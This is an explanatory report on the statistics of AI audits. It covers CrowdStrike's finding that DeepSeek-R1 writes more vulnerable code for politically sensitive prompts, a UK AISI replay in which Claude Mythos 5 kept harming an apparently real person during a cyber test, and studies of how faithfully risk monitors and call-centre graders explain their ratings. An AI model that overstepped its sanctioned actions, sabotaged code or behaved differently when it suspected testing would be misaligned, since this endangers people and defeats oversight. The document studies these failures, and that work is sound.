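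AttriCoT therefore measures how much a particular later sentence depended on an earlier one, given the rest of the text. Thought Anchors measures how the final answers would change if the model had written something different at that point, and Thought Branches measures how they would change if the original idea also did not reappear later. These measures can differ considerably. In Bogdan and colleagues' comparison, scores from their fixed-text method and from resampling had an average rank correlation of 0.20.

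Both resampling methods leave the customer's file unchanged, so they measure the effect of the model writing about nationality in its reasoning, not the effect of the nationality line in the file. AttriCoT can remove that line, but it keeps the reasoning the model wrote when the line was present. Measuring the line's full effect on the flag rate therefore requires fresh runs without it.

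## Tracing insecure code to trigger words in DeepSeek-R1

In November 2025 the US security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model released that January, writes less secure code when a prompt mentions subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. According to *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the model wrote code with severe vulnerabilities in 19% of runs with an ordinary prompt and in 27.2% of runs when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. The finding is a difference between two rates, though some readers took it as evidence of what China intends. CrowdStrike published enough to check part of the finding.

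### Fifty tasks and 121 prompts

CrowdStrike gave the model 50 coding tasks from ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. Each task came with the instruction "You are a helpful assistant that generates code", followed by a setting, a political reference, both or neither. One version ended "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". None of the additions were relevant to the tasks. CrowdStrike ran every task five times with each of the 121 versions of the instruction, for a total of 30,250 runs per model.

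The company ran the full 671-billion-parameter model without DeepSeek's app or online service. This rules out filters added by the service and lets others test exactly the same model today.

A second language model, the judge, graded the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A human annotator also graded 85 responses, and the judge was 91% accurate at identifying whether code was vulnerable. If the judge makes mistakes equally often on secure and vulnerable code, a true difference of 10 percentage points in the vulnerability rate would show up as about 8, so random grading errors tend to hide an effect. Errors that depend on the trigger would be worse, because they could be mistaken for an effect of the trigger. A web page written for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, may well contain the group's name, and the judge might grade it more harshly as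 a result. CrowdStrike could hardly have noticed such a bias, because it had fewer human-checked responses than versions of the prompt.

### Redoing the calculation

Each version of the prompt had 50 × 5 = 250 runs, so 27.2% is exactly 68 runs. The 19% baseline is rounded and must be 47 or 48 runs if it also comes from a single version. The difference of 8.2 points has a standard error of about 3.75 points, so it is 2.2 standard errors from zero. The p-value is between 0.026 and 0.034, depending on the baseline count, and the 95% interval runs from about 1 to 16 points. The relative increase is 43%, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%.

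The Tibet prompt also adds two things to the baseline, a mention of Tibet and an industrial control system. The Washington Post published more of CrowdStrike's rates in September 2025, and Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* quotes them. Together, the two sets of figures allow a closer comparison.

| Prompt | Vulnerable code | Runs out of 250 |
|---|---|---|
| No additions | 19% | 47 or 48 |
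| Industrial control system | 22.8% | 57 |
| Industrial control system in Tibet | 27.2% | 68 |
| Industrial control system run by the Islamic State | 42.1% | no whole number fits |

If the September and November figures come from the same runs, nearly half of the increase remains when the prompt doesn't mention Tibet. The leave-one-out effect of "based in Tibet" is then 4.4 points, or 11 runs out of 250. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time (p = 0.26).

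The Islamic State figure can't be a share of 250 runs, since 105 runs would be 42.0% and 106 would be 42.4%. DeepSeek refused 61% of requests for that group, so CrowdStrike probably left the refusals out. A count of 40 out of 95 answers would fit, and the difference from the plain control-system prompt would have a p-value of about 0.0004. But if the model refused some kinds of task more than others, the 95 answers come from a different mix of tasks, which could raise or lower the rate even if the model writes code just as carefully.

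### 120 chances to find a difference

A p-value of 0.03 is weaker evidence when it comes from one of many comparisons. CrowdStrike could compare 120 versions of the prompt with the baseline. If none of the additions had an effect, about six of those comparisons would still be significant at the 5% level, and about three of those would show less secure code. The most striking result would therefore nearly always be significant, even though it arose by chance.

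The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the threshold by the number of comparisons. Here the corrected threshold is 0.05/120, or about 0.0004, and the p-value for the Tibet result is about 70 times larger. To pass, a version would have needed vulnerable code in about 33% of its runs. The correction keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but it also makes real effects easy to miss. By the sample-size formula used for the clinical agent, an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 19% to 27.2% at this threshold would require about 1,000 runs per version.

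CrowdStrike would not need to correct for multiple comparisons if it had specified this one prompt before running the test, but its report doesn't indicate that it did. The report says several additions made a statistically significant difference, including mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, but doesn't name the statistical test or any correction. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects cherry-picking because the report gives a rate for one very specific scenario and none for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in other settings.

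CrowdStrike's worked example is even weaker evidence. The model wrote secure payment code with the plain prompt, and seriously flawed code when the prompt mentioned a financial institution in Tibet. Even if the addition had no effect and both prompts produced insecure code 19% of the time, a pair of runs would show this pattern 15% of the time, so such pairs would be easy to find among 50 tasks with five runs each.

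### Five runs of one task

The p-value of 0.03 was calculated as if all 250 runs were independent, but they are five runs of each of 50 tasks. If the model always makes the same mistake on a login form, five runs of that task give little more information about its coding in general than one.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that the five runs of each task always agree. The plain prompt gives vulnerable code on 10 tasks and the Tibet prompt on 14, with three tasks in common. The totals are then 50 and 70 out of 250 runs, and the usual test gives p = 0.04. However, the Tibet prompt makes 11 tasks worse and 7 better, and an exact McNemar test on those 18 tasks gives p = 0.48. In this example, the wording clearly affects particular tasks, but there is no good evidence that it makes code less secure overall.

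The evidence could also be stronger than p = 0.03 if the trigger makes nearly every task slightly riskier, because comparing each task with and without the trigger removes the differences in difficulty between tasks. CrowdStrike's totals fit either case. A table with the number of vulnerable answers for each task would show which is true.

### A pattern over related triggers

Several modest results in the direction a theory predicts can be better evidence than one large result chosen after seeing the data. Suppose CrowdStrike took 12 settings, such as a hospital or a bank, and compared each with the same setting in Tibet. If "Tibet" had no effect, each comparison would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of all 12 going the same way would be 2/4,096, or about 0.0005. The combined result would therefore be significant even if no single comparison was. Because this is one test,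 it needs no correction for multiple comparisons.

The comparisons need separate baselines, though. If CrowdStrike compares six sensitive triggers with the same 250 baseline runs, and those runs happen to contain few vulnerabilities, all six triggers will look harmful. If the triggers have no real effect, the chance that all six show more vulnerabilities than the baseline is 1 in 7 with a shared baseline and 1 in 64 with separate ones. Reusing the same 50 tasks also allows an odd reaction to one or two of them to recur in every setting.

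The published results lean in the predicted direction. Tibet, Taiwan, Uyghurs and Falun Gong are all among the triggers associated with worse code, and Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* reports that the most secure code was for American customers. "Based in the USA" is a useful control edit because it has the same form as "based in Tibet". Without the rates, nobody outside CrowdStrike can tell how consistent the pattern is.

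Refusals are much clearer evidence that the words matter. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests for Falun Gong, and the Washington Post reported no outright refusals for any region or cause except Falun Gong and the Islamic State. Even if each of the 50 tasks counted as only one observation, 45% would be about six standard errors from zero, so the result would hold after any reasonable correction. This shows a political influence on whether the model writes code, which is a separate question from how secure the code is.

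### A failed replication

The LessWrong user gersonkroiz and a collaborator tried to reproduce the result in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*. They ran 20 tasks five times each with two of CrowdStrike's triggers and a control, and saw no noticeable difference. They also found no difference when they replaced the five-point grade with yes-or-no questions about specific flaws, or when they used 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a test that checks code with automatic analysis instead of a language model.

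The replication is weaker evidence against CrowdStrike's finding than it may seem. At CrowdStrike's rates, a test with 100 runs per prompt would detect the difference less than a third of the time. A test with the 282 samples would detect it nearly two-thirds of the time if their rates were similar. But in the replication's tasks, the control prompt already produced vulnerable code about 85% of the time, which left little room for a trigger to raise that rate.

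The gap between 85% and 19% for the same model is larger than any trigger effect CrowdStrike reported. A commenter who read some of the code agreed that it was insecure, so the tasks or the definition of "vulnerable" probably differ. The replicators say that they have no security background and that CrowdStrike left out many details of its design. Whether the triggers affect code security will remain an open question until someone reruns the original tasks with the original grading instructions.

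CrowdStrike found similar and often stronger effects in a 70-billion-parameter model trained on R1's answers. Its report has no results for DeepSeek's later models, which may not show the same effect. When Facchini repeated a bias audit across successive models, DeepSeek's models changed the most.

### Reasons and intentions

Even if a larger test confirmed that the triggers make code less secure, it would not explain why. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to decide, but suggests that training the model to follow party values may have taught it to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something negative, and that this affects its code. The Washington Post's report adds that training examples from Tibet or Xinjiang may be of lower quality. A commenter on Slashdot proposes that any irrelevant detail distracts the model, so mentioning Monty Python might have the same effect.

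CrowdStrike could test all of these explanations by adding more controls to its list. If the cause is distraction, mentioning an odd but uncontroversial customer should also raise the rate. If the cause is poor training examples, other regions with little published code should have the same effect, regardless of the Chinese government's view of them. A negative association would explain why prompts mentioning the Islamic State have the highest published rate, but that group has a bad reputation everywhere, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of Chinese politics in particular.

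Deliberate sabotage and an accident of training could produce the same 8.2-point difference. Distinguishing them would take evidence from inside DeepSeek, such as training data or instructions to staff. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code, but FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, wrote that the report highlights combined threats of "adversarial influence and cyber espionage". Uren quotes a Republican congressman who said the report showed that the Communist Party would use "any tool at its disposal" against US security.

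### The UK AI Security Institute's replay

A British investigation in 2026 applied the same kind of comparison to a much larger effect. In July, during a cybersecurity test run by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to harm people unconnected with the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious one, the model had described its target as a simulated character. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether better information would have stopped it.

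They restarted that run just before the harmful step, with a simulator in place of the internet. At that point the model was relying on a written summary of its earlier work, so they could change what it knew by editing the summary. They added up to 16 statements indicating that the person was real and outside the exercise, and ran the model 25 times at each of nine levels. The rate of harmful action didn't fall, and even with all 16 statements the model continued in every run. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

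The drop from 25 to 3 has a p-value far below one in a billion, so it would remain significant after any correction for multiple comparisons. Twenty-five runs are more than enough to detect a difference of 88 percentage points, while CrowdStrike's 250 are barely enough to detect one of 8. The finding of no effect for the 16 statements is less precise, because 25 out of 25 is compatible with a true rate as low as 86%.

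The original summary used misleading words such as "persona" and "sim". Järviniemi and colleagues replaced them with neutral ones in every condition, and the model still took the harmful action. The words were therefore not necessary for the action from that point on, though they may have contributed to the original decision.

The replay starts from a run chosen for its bad outcome, so its rates describe what the model does from that point, not how often it reaches that point. The replay also covers only one situation, much like one of CrowdStrike's 50 tasks. The team therefore built 100 different simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 reached the most serious stage in 60% of runs, and the rates for seven other models were between 0% and 32%.

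Lack of information doesn't explain the behaviour well. Once the summary contained about four of the added statements, Mythos 5 usually acknowledged, when asked directly, that continuing would harm a real person, yet it carried on when it resumed the task. Several other models showed a similar gap between what they acknowledged and what they did, although for some it nearly vanished when the team asked whether the person was real. The team also listed 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers, all of which supported the conclusion that the person was simulated. The team suspects that training rewarded finishing the task, but calls its evidence indirect because it lacks details of the training.

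Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, never attacked in the replay. It also showed more signs of suspecting that its alignment was being tested, which may partly explain its better result.

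## Testing what drives a prompt-risk monitor

Asking a monitor what drives its ratings is the quickest way to find out, but the answer may be wrong. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested such answers at the US bank BNY. They had language models rate prompts for risk and name the features that influenced each rating most, then used ablation to check whether those features mattered.

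The test covered eight configurations of five models: Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and GPT-5.4 at four levels of reasoning effort. Each configuration rated 100 synthetic prompts from 1 (benign) to 5 (critical). Every prompt combined a harmless request with three or four risk segments, which the software could delete separately. The segments came from eight categories, including profanity, personal information, requests for illegal advice, and jailbreaks (attempts to make a model ignore its rules). With each rating, the model listed three categories in order of their influence on the rating.

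### Deleting one segment or keeping only that one

To test whether segment f was necessary, the team deleted it and ran the rest of the prompt three times. To test whether it was sufficient, they kept it with the harmless request, deleted the other risk segments, and again ran the result three times. The scores are

PN(f) = (1/n) Σ 1[M(x₋f) ≠ y]

PS(f) = (1/n) Σ 1[M(x₊f) = y]

Here y is the original rating, M is the model, x₋f is the prompt without the risk segment, and x₊f is the prompt with only that segment. 1[…] equals 1 when the condition is true and 0 otherwise, and n is the number of valid responses, normally three. PN is the share of trials in which the rating changed when the segment was removed, and PS is the share in which the rating stayed the same when only that segment was kept.

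BNY has not released its prompts, so this example is invented. A user asks for a summary of meeting notes. The prompt also contains a client's home address, a swear word, an order to ignore all safety rules, and a question about hiding income from the tax office. The model rates the prompt 4 and lists the jailbreak attempt first, illegal advice second, and personal information third.

| Segment | Place in the explanation | Ratings without it | PN | Ratings with only it | PS |
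|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak attempt | 1 | 4, 4, 3 | 1/3 | 3, 3, 3 | 0 |
| Illegal advice | 2 | 3, 2, 3 | 1 | 4, 4, 3 | 2/3 |
| Personal information | 3 | 4, 4, 4 | 0 | 2, 2, 2 | 0 |
| Profanity | Not cited | 4, 5, 4 | 1/3 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 |

The tax question matters most by both measures, although the model ranked it second. Deleting the swear word raised the rating by one point in one trial. That change counts as much as a fall from 4 to 1 would, and it is enough to give the uncited swear word a higher score than the cited personal information.

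### How well the stated order matches

For each response, the team computed the Spearman rank correlation between the order of the three cited features and their scores. The correlation is 1 when the two orders agree and −1 when they are reversed. In the invented example, it is 0.5 for necessity and 0 for sufficiency.

For comparison, the same models recommended one of 13 financial advisors to each of 100 synthetic clients. Each client had 18 features, such as age, net worth and financial goals. To test necessity, the team changed a feature to the valid value most different from the original, for example from the highest income bracket to the lowest. To test sufficiency, they marked the other 17 features as unknown.

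| Task | Correlation with necessity | Correlation with sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt monitoring | 0.431 | 0.580 |
| Advisor recommendation | 0.349 | 0.354 |

Random rankings would have an average correlation of about zero, so the models' rankings contain some information. Gemini had the highest correlations in prompt monitoring, at 0.711 and 0.755. Claude Haiku's ranking had almost no correlation with necessity (0.014) and a modest one with sufficiency (0.354).

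Noise is unlikely to have produced these positive averages. Suppose none of the three cited segments matters, but one rating changes by chance when a segment is tested. That segment scores 1/3 and the others score 0. The correlation is 0.87, 0 or −0.87 depending on whether the segment is first, second or third, which averages to zero. Such chance changes pull the overall average towards zero, so the true agreement is probably somewhat better than the table shows. Ties also pull the average down, since even a perfect ranking can reach only 0.87 when two of the three scores are equal.

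### Too much credit for jailbreaks

When a category was present in a prompt, the models cited it most often if it was a jailbreak attempt. But harmful requests and requests for illegal advice had higher average necessity and sufficiency than jailbreak attempts. A reviewer who counted citations would therefore overestimate how much jailbreak attempts drive the ratings.

Pawar and colleagues suggest that this gap arises because the models name the category that sounds most critical. Rerun variation is a poor explanation. If the eight categories were equally common, each would appear in about 44 prompts, and its average necessity would be based on roughly 1,000 trials across the eight configurations. Redundancy doesn't explain the gap well either. A jailbreak attempt would have lower necessity if a harmful request kept the rating high after the software deleted the jailbreak, but the jailbreak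 also scored lower when it was the only risk left.

They also report that citation frequency follows influence less closely in prompt monitoring than in advisor recommendation. The correlation was 0.690 for necessity and 0.500 for sufficiency across the eight risk categories, compared with 0.903 and 0.808 across the 18 client features. With eight categories, a correlation must be at least about 0.74 to be significant at the 5% level, so the difference between the tasks is much less certain than the result for jailbreaks.

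### More reasoning, fewer omissions

The team counted an omission whenever an uncited feature scored higher than the lowest-scoring cited one. For GPT-5.4, omissions under sufficiency fell steadily as reasoning effort increased.

| Reasoning effort | Omissions, prompt monitoring | Omissions, advisor recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 76% |
| Low | 12% | 60% |
| Medium | 9% | 48% |
| High | 3% | 40% |

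The order of the cited features did not improve in the same way. In prompt monitoring, its correlation with necessity fell from 0.414 without reasoning to 0.356 at high effort, and its correlation with sufficiency fell from 0.524 to 0.480.

The fall in omissions is too large to be chance, but it may not mean the model chose its citations better. An uncited feature has to score strictly higher to count as an omission. If the model rarely gives a single risk the same rating as the whole prompt when it reasons more, most sufficiency scores will be zero and ties will replace omissions. The average sufficiency scores at each level of effort would show whether this happened, but the paper doesn't give them.

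*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used a different test, which measured how much a model's explanation helps other models predict its answers to similar questions. More reasoning improved the explanations slightly for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and not at all for GPT-5.2.

Temperature may also have differed between the effort levels. Pawar and colleagues write that they queried every model at temperature zero, but some of these models don't allow that. GPT-5.4 accepts a temperature setting only when reasoning is off, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, and Claude Sonnet 5 rejects it altogether, according to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5*. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.5 Flash* advises developers to remove the setting because the model "manages its own sampling".

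The team doesn't name the interface it used for all the models. Some interfaces drop settings that a model can't use. For example, OpenRouter ignores the temperature setting for Claude Sonnet 5 and still completes the request, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. If BNY's interface did the same, at least four of the eight configurations were probably sampling at random.

### What an unchanged prompt would score

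Even at a true temperature of zero, a rating can change between identical requests. Pawar and colleagues report no reruns of the unchanged prompts to measure how often this happens, so they have no baseline rate to subtract from their results.

The missing floor matters more because the original rating comes from a single run. Suppose the monitor rates an unchanged prompt 4 in 80% of runs and 5 in the rest. A segment with no influence then has an expected necessity score of 0.2 if the original run gave 4, but 0.8 if it gave 5. This error affects every segment, so one unusual original rating can make them all look necessary but not sufficient.

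Three trials give a very coarse estimate because the only possible scores are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. A segment that changes the rating 10% of the time will score 0 in 73% of tests and at least 1/3 in the other 27%.

Each explanation has three places for features. The paper reports that 24% of these places held a different feature when the team sent the same prompt again. Some of these changes may be features swapping places, but some features counted as uncited would probably have been cited in another run.

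A control edit in the paper's appendix also suggests a lot of background variation. For Opus and Haiku, the team replaced a risk segment with another from the same category, such as one piece of profanity with another. This changed the rating in about 31% of trials, whether the model had ranked the segment first, second or third. Some replacements may have been milder or more serious than the originals. Still, deleting the third-ranked segment changed the rating in only 22% of trials across all eight configurations, which is weak evidence that the category itself matters.

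### The best of fifteen against the worst of three

In the advisor task, Pawar and colleagues found an omission in 57.6% of responses under necessity and 58.1% under sufficiency. Each response has three cited features and 15 uncited ones, and they compared the highest score among the uncited features with the lowest among the cited ones.

The highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high. If N scores measure the same quantity and differ only by normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, the highest overestimates it on average by

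σ × m(N)

where m(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) uses this formula for the winner's curse, the tendency of the highest bidder in an auction to have overestimated the item's value. For one score, m is 0, and for 15 it is about 1.74. Choosing the lowest of three cited scores adds an error in the other direction.

With only three trials per feature, it is more accurate to count accidents directly. Suppose that none of the 15 uncited features matters and that each trial has a 2% chance of an accidental change. The chance that at least one of them scores 1/3 or more is

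1 − 0.98^(15 × 3) = 0.60

For one uncited feature, the probability is only 1 − 0.98³, or about 0.06. CrowdStrike's 120 prompt versions raise a multiple-comparisons problem for the same reason, but here the selection is part of the measure.

| Accidental change per trial | One uncited feature scores at least 1/3 | At least one of 15 does |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 60% |
| 5% | 14% | 90% |
| 12% | 32% | over 99% |

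The true rate of disagreement between runs is unknown for these tasks, and similar tasks give different figures. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 graded answers three times at temperature zero and gave 94% of them the same score each time, so two runs differed on 4–6% of answers on average. In *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025), a model rated the risk of 57 interactions twice and gave 12% of them a different level the second time.

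The table also assumes that every case is equally unstable. The accidents probably cluster in a few cases, as they did with the clinical agent and the two GPT models that *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested as judges. If they all occurred in 4% of cases, and each trial in those cases was a coin toss, the average rate would still be 2%, but only about 4% of cases would contain an uncited feature with an accidental score.

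The 60% is close to the reported 57.6% only by coincidence. If accidents occurred at a uniform rate of 2%, the highest-scoring uncited feature would have an average score of about 0.2, but the study found 0.698. To produce that average, independent accidents would have to occur in about 24% of trials, nearly three times the floor that Bellibatlu and colleagues measured for Claude Haiku. Some uncited features therefore almost certainly influence the recommendation.

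But the comparison can report a false omission even when the features have real effects. Suppose all 18 features are equally influential, each changing the recommendation in 30% of trials. No choice of three features would be better than another, yet the comparison would report an omission in about 99% of responses.

A pilot in the same paper shows how much the choice of comparison matters. GPT-5.4 without reasoning ranked all 18 features for 40 clients. The fourth-ranked feature scored higher than the third-ranked one in 7.7% of responses, while at least one of the 15 features below third place scored higher than the weakest of the top three in 55.0%. Noise doesn't account for the whole difference, because those 15 features include more that could really matter than the fourth-ranked feature alone.

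The explanations look better when necessity is averaged over several features. The three cited features had an average necessity of 0.584, slightly higher than the 0.561 for the three highest-scoring uncited features. The comparison favored the uncited features, because the team picked them after seeing the scores.

### Why prompts with few risks suffer less

Prompt monitoring leaves much less room for selection. If a prompt has three risk segments and the model cites all three, none is left uncited. If the prompt has four and the model still cites three, the uncited segment has a 6% chance of scoring above zero at a 2% accident rate.

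However, the lowest of three cited scores is still selected for being low, so it can fall below the uncited score by chance. If each of the four segments had a 30% chance of changing the rating in each trial, the uncited one would score higher than the lowest-scoring cited one about 53% of the time. The study found omissions in 25.8% of prompts under necessity and 8.9% under sufficiency.

Some of these omissions may be differences in labeling. When a model cites a category that has no stored segment in the prompt, the team scores that citation as zero. Categories such as "harmful request" and "illegal advice" overlap, so a model could identify the right text under the wrong label and seem to have left out an important feature.

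Even so, the averages suggest that some omissions are real. Deleting the highest-scoring uncited segment changed the rating in 36.5% of trials, compared with 22.4% for the third-ranked segment. Prompts with uncited segments usually have only one, so picking the highest-scoring one can explain little of this difference. However, the two averages come from different sets of prompts, because many prompts have no uncited segment.

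### Studies that leave a margin for noise

*Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can report what influenced their answers, using a rule whose result a single unusual sample can't easily change. The researchers gave models a question with a suggested answer, then removed the suggestion and sampled four new answers. If a model had given the suggested answer, they counted the suggestion as influential when that answer appeared at most once in the four new samples, and as not influential when it appeared at least three times. They didn't score cases where it appeared twice. They then asked eleven frontier models whether they had relied on the suggestion. The models' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on influential and non-influential suggestions, was between 0.50 and 0.66, where guessing gives 0.50.

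In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used 30 responses to each version of a prompt. They counted an edit as a cause of a behaviour if it changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as not a cause if it changed it by at most 15. With 30 responses on each side, 50 points is about four standard errors, so chance would rarely produce it. This rule leaves out moderate effects, between 15 and 50 points.

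Mayne and colleagues instead measured the randomness. Explanations removed 35.6% of the errors other models made when predicting Qwen3-32B's answers. The team ran the questions repeatedly and estimated that, because the answers varied, even perfectly predicting the model's most likely answers would have removed only 77.8% of the errors. That is more than twice what the explanations achieved, so most of their shortfall has a cause other than randomness. BNY's study needs the same kind of estimate.

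### The missing reruns

Pawar and colleagues could get one by running each unchanged prompt again, in the same period as the edited ones and in random order. If r is the share of these reruns that differ from the original rating y, then on average

PN(f) − r = P(y | x) − P(y | x₋f)

The right-hand side is the leave-one-out effect on the probability of the original rating. An irrelevant segment gets an expected score of zero, however unusual that rating was. Both sets of runs are compared with the same fixed rating, so the difference gives the effect itself, whereas the clinical agent's flip rates gave its square.

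Sufficiency needs a different baseline, because a model given no information about a client may recommend the same general-purpose advisor every time. If that advisor was also the original choice, every feature will look sufficient. The team would have to run the profile with all 18 features marked as unknown, and the harmless request with no risk segments, then subtract how often those runs match the original output. The result would still depend on what stays in the input. Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath proved in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe* (2026) that whether an explanation is sufficient can depend on the range of inputs considered.

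Neither baseline removes the selection effect. To remove it, the team could use the existing trials to choose the strongest uncited feature and the weakest cited one, then run new trials of both and compare only those results. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) used this approach on AI leaderboards in *SOTA or Luck?*, choosing the leader on half the tasks and scoring it on the other half. The leader's original score was off by an average of 2.38 percentage points across 14 benchmarks.

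Testing 18 features for necessity and sufficiency takes 108 runs per client. Rerunning the unchanged profile ten times would add about 9% more runs, and three new trials of each selected feature would add about 11%. Ten reruns are enough to estimate how often recommendations change by chance on average across 100 clients, but not for one client, since a recommendation that never changes in ten runs could still change up to a quarter of the time.

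BNY may already have some of these reruns. To change an ordered feature such as age, the software replaces its value with the one equally far from the other end of the list. In a list with an odd number of values, this replaces the middle one with itself. Unless the software skipped those cases, it sent the original profile again, and any change in the recommendation was noise.

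## Bias in monitors of call-centre staff and image prompts

Some call centres use language models to grade their staff from transcripts. The model answers questions such as whether the employee resolved the customer's issue, and writes coaching notes. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) tested whether changing details that shouldn't matter altered the grades given by 18 models. Unlike the BNY team, the researchers also reran unchanged inputs. They work for Observe.AI, which sells software that scores call-centre staff (Observe.AI web page, *Redefining QA*).

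### Thirteen changes to a call

The audit used 30 yes-or-no questions and 3,000 transcripts of real calls from 12 industries. The team changed 13 attributes, one at a time. Four concern the employee's identity (gender, ethnicity, religion and disability), five the context of the call, and four the employee's style of speaking. For ethnicity and religion, one version changes only the employee's name, while another also adds phrases such as "Inshallah". The table shows how often some of these changes flipped an answer, averaged over the 18 models.

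| What changed | Average flip rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing (rerun) | 3.8% |
| Ethnicity, name only | 6.0% |
| Gender | 6.8% |
| Politeness | 6.9% |
| Past performance scores | 9.0% |
| Customer's status, such as "VIP" | 9.6% |
| Ethnicity, name and phrases | 9.7% |
| Notes from earlier coaching | 16.4% |

The team measured the rerun rate by sending the original transcripts to each model several times with the same prompt and settings. Rates for single models, such as 1.33%, 4.33% and 9.00%, correspond to whole counts out of 300, so each model's rerun rate probably comes from about 300 comparisons.

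### Similar flip rates, different evidence

Averages over 18 models hide large differences in steadiness. Three of the models, all run at temperature zero, show why the floor matters. The last column assumes the floor is the same for the original and changed transcripts.

| Model | Flip rate after a change | Flip rate on reruns | Excess | Typical shift in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 10.57% | 0.00% | 10.57 points | 0.33 |
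| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.41% | 1.33% | 4.08 points | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10.88% | 9.00% | 1.88 points | 0.14 |

Haiku and R1 have almost the same flip rate, but nearly all of R1's flips could come from rerun variation. As with the clinical agent, the flip rate's excess over the average floor is the square of the shift in probability. R1's excess is 0.0188, so its typical shift is √0.0188, or about 0.14. That could mean a shift of 0.14 on every call, or a complete reversal on about 2% of calls and no effect on the rest.

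Even that excess is uncertain. If R1's floor comes from 300 comparisons, the true floor could be from about 6% to 13%, a range that includes 10.88%. The team also measured the floor only for the original transcripts, but the calculation requires the average floor over both versions.

Mayilvaghanan and colleagues write that the effect of the changes exceeds rerun variation for every model and measure. R1's confidence scores are an exception, moving by an average of 7.22 points out of 100 after a change and 7.25 points when nothing had changed.

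Sonnet 4 has the lowest flip rate of all 18 models, and the team calls it the fairest. Its flip rate is half of R1's, but its excess is more than twice R1's. On this evidence, R1 is a less reliable grader than Sonnet 4, but we can't conclude that it is more biased.

Haiku's result is much clearer. It had no flips on reruns, so its true rerun flip rate is unlikely to be much above 1%, and sampling noise can't explain a flip rate of 10.57%. A call centre that runs Haiku at a higher temperature would probably see some variation between reruns, and would need to measure its own rerun flip rate.

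### The time and the weather

A floor of zero doesn't show that Haiku reacted to the employee's identity or history. It may react to any change in the text, which is why the audits of medical questions added paraphrases as controls. The call-centre audit has no paraphrase control, but one of its 13 changes serves a similar purpose by adding irrelevant facts, such as "Call took place at 3:00 PM on a rainy day", or details of the phone system or the queue.

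In a second test, on synthetic calls with eight models, adding these facts flipped 6.9% of answers on average. Changing the employee's gender flipped 6.4%, and changing only the name to suggest another ethnicity flipped 5.7%. On the real calls, which were scored out of 100 for how much the employee needs to improve, adding the irrelevant facts moved the score by 6.9 points and changing the gender moved it by 3.5. So the flips after a change of name or gender are weak evidence of prejudice, since adding irrelevant facts such as the weather had at least as large an effect. The comparison isn't exact, because the added facts differ in length from the other edits, and one of them, a busy queue, might be a fair excuse for a short call.

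The effect of coaching notes is harder to dismiss, because a note such as "Needs to improve empathy" changed the improvement score by 25.6 points on average, nearly four times as much as the irrelevant facts did. The team attributes this to anchoring, where an earlier judgment pulls the next one towards it. That is plausible, but the audit reports only the size of each difference, not its direction. For the same reason, the results don't show which gender or ethnic group received the lower grades.

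Some flips after a change of style may be correct. One question asks whether the employee matched the customer's tone, and the instructions for that question list sounding "robotic, scripted, or overly formal" as a fault. One of the style edits makes the employee overly formal, so a model that changes its answer after that edit is following the instructions.

### Telling the model to be fair

The team also gave eight models a prompt telling them to ignore identity, history and style. The flip rate fell by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points for seven of them, including Sonnet 4, whose rate fell by 2.5 points to about 2.9%. Haiku's rose slightly. The team describes the improvements as modest. It did not test R1.

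They may have little to do with fairness, because the new prompt changed other things too. The original prompt instructs the model to collect evidence and reason before it answers, whereas the new one instructs it to answer first, and to answer "No" whenever the transcript lacks explicit evidence. A model that answers "No" more often has fewer answers that can flip, whether or not it is fairer. Accuracy and rerun rates under the new prompt would help separate these explanations, but the paper compares only flip rates and score differences.

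A call centre can more simply remove the largest effect, the influence of the coaching notes on the grade, by sending the transcript without them.

### Image prompts in five dialects

Image generators often filter prompts before producing an image. *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, August 2026) tested whether such filters treat a request differently when it is in a dialect. The team started with 2,400 harmless and 2,216 harmful prompts in standard American English. GPT-5.4 rewrote each one in African American, Chicano, Colloquial Singaporean, Indian and Jamaican English, which made 23,080 pairs.

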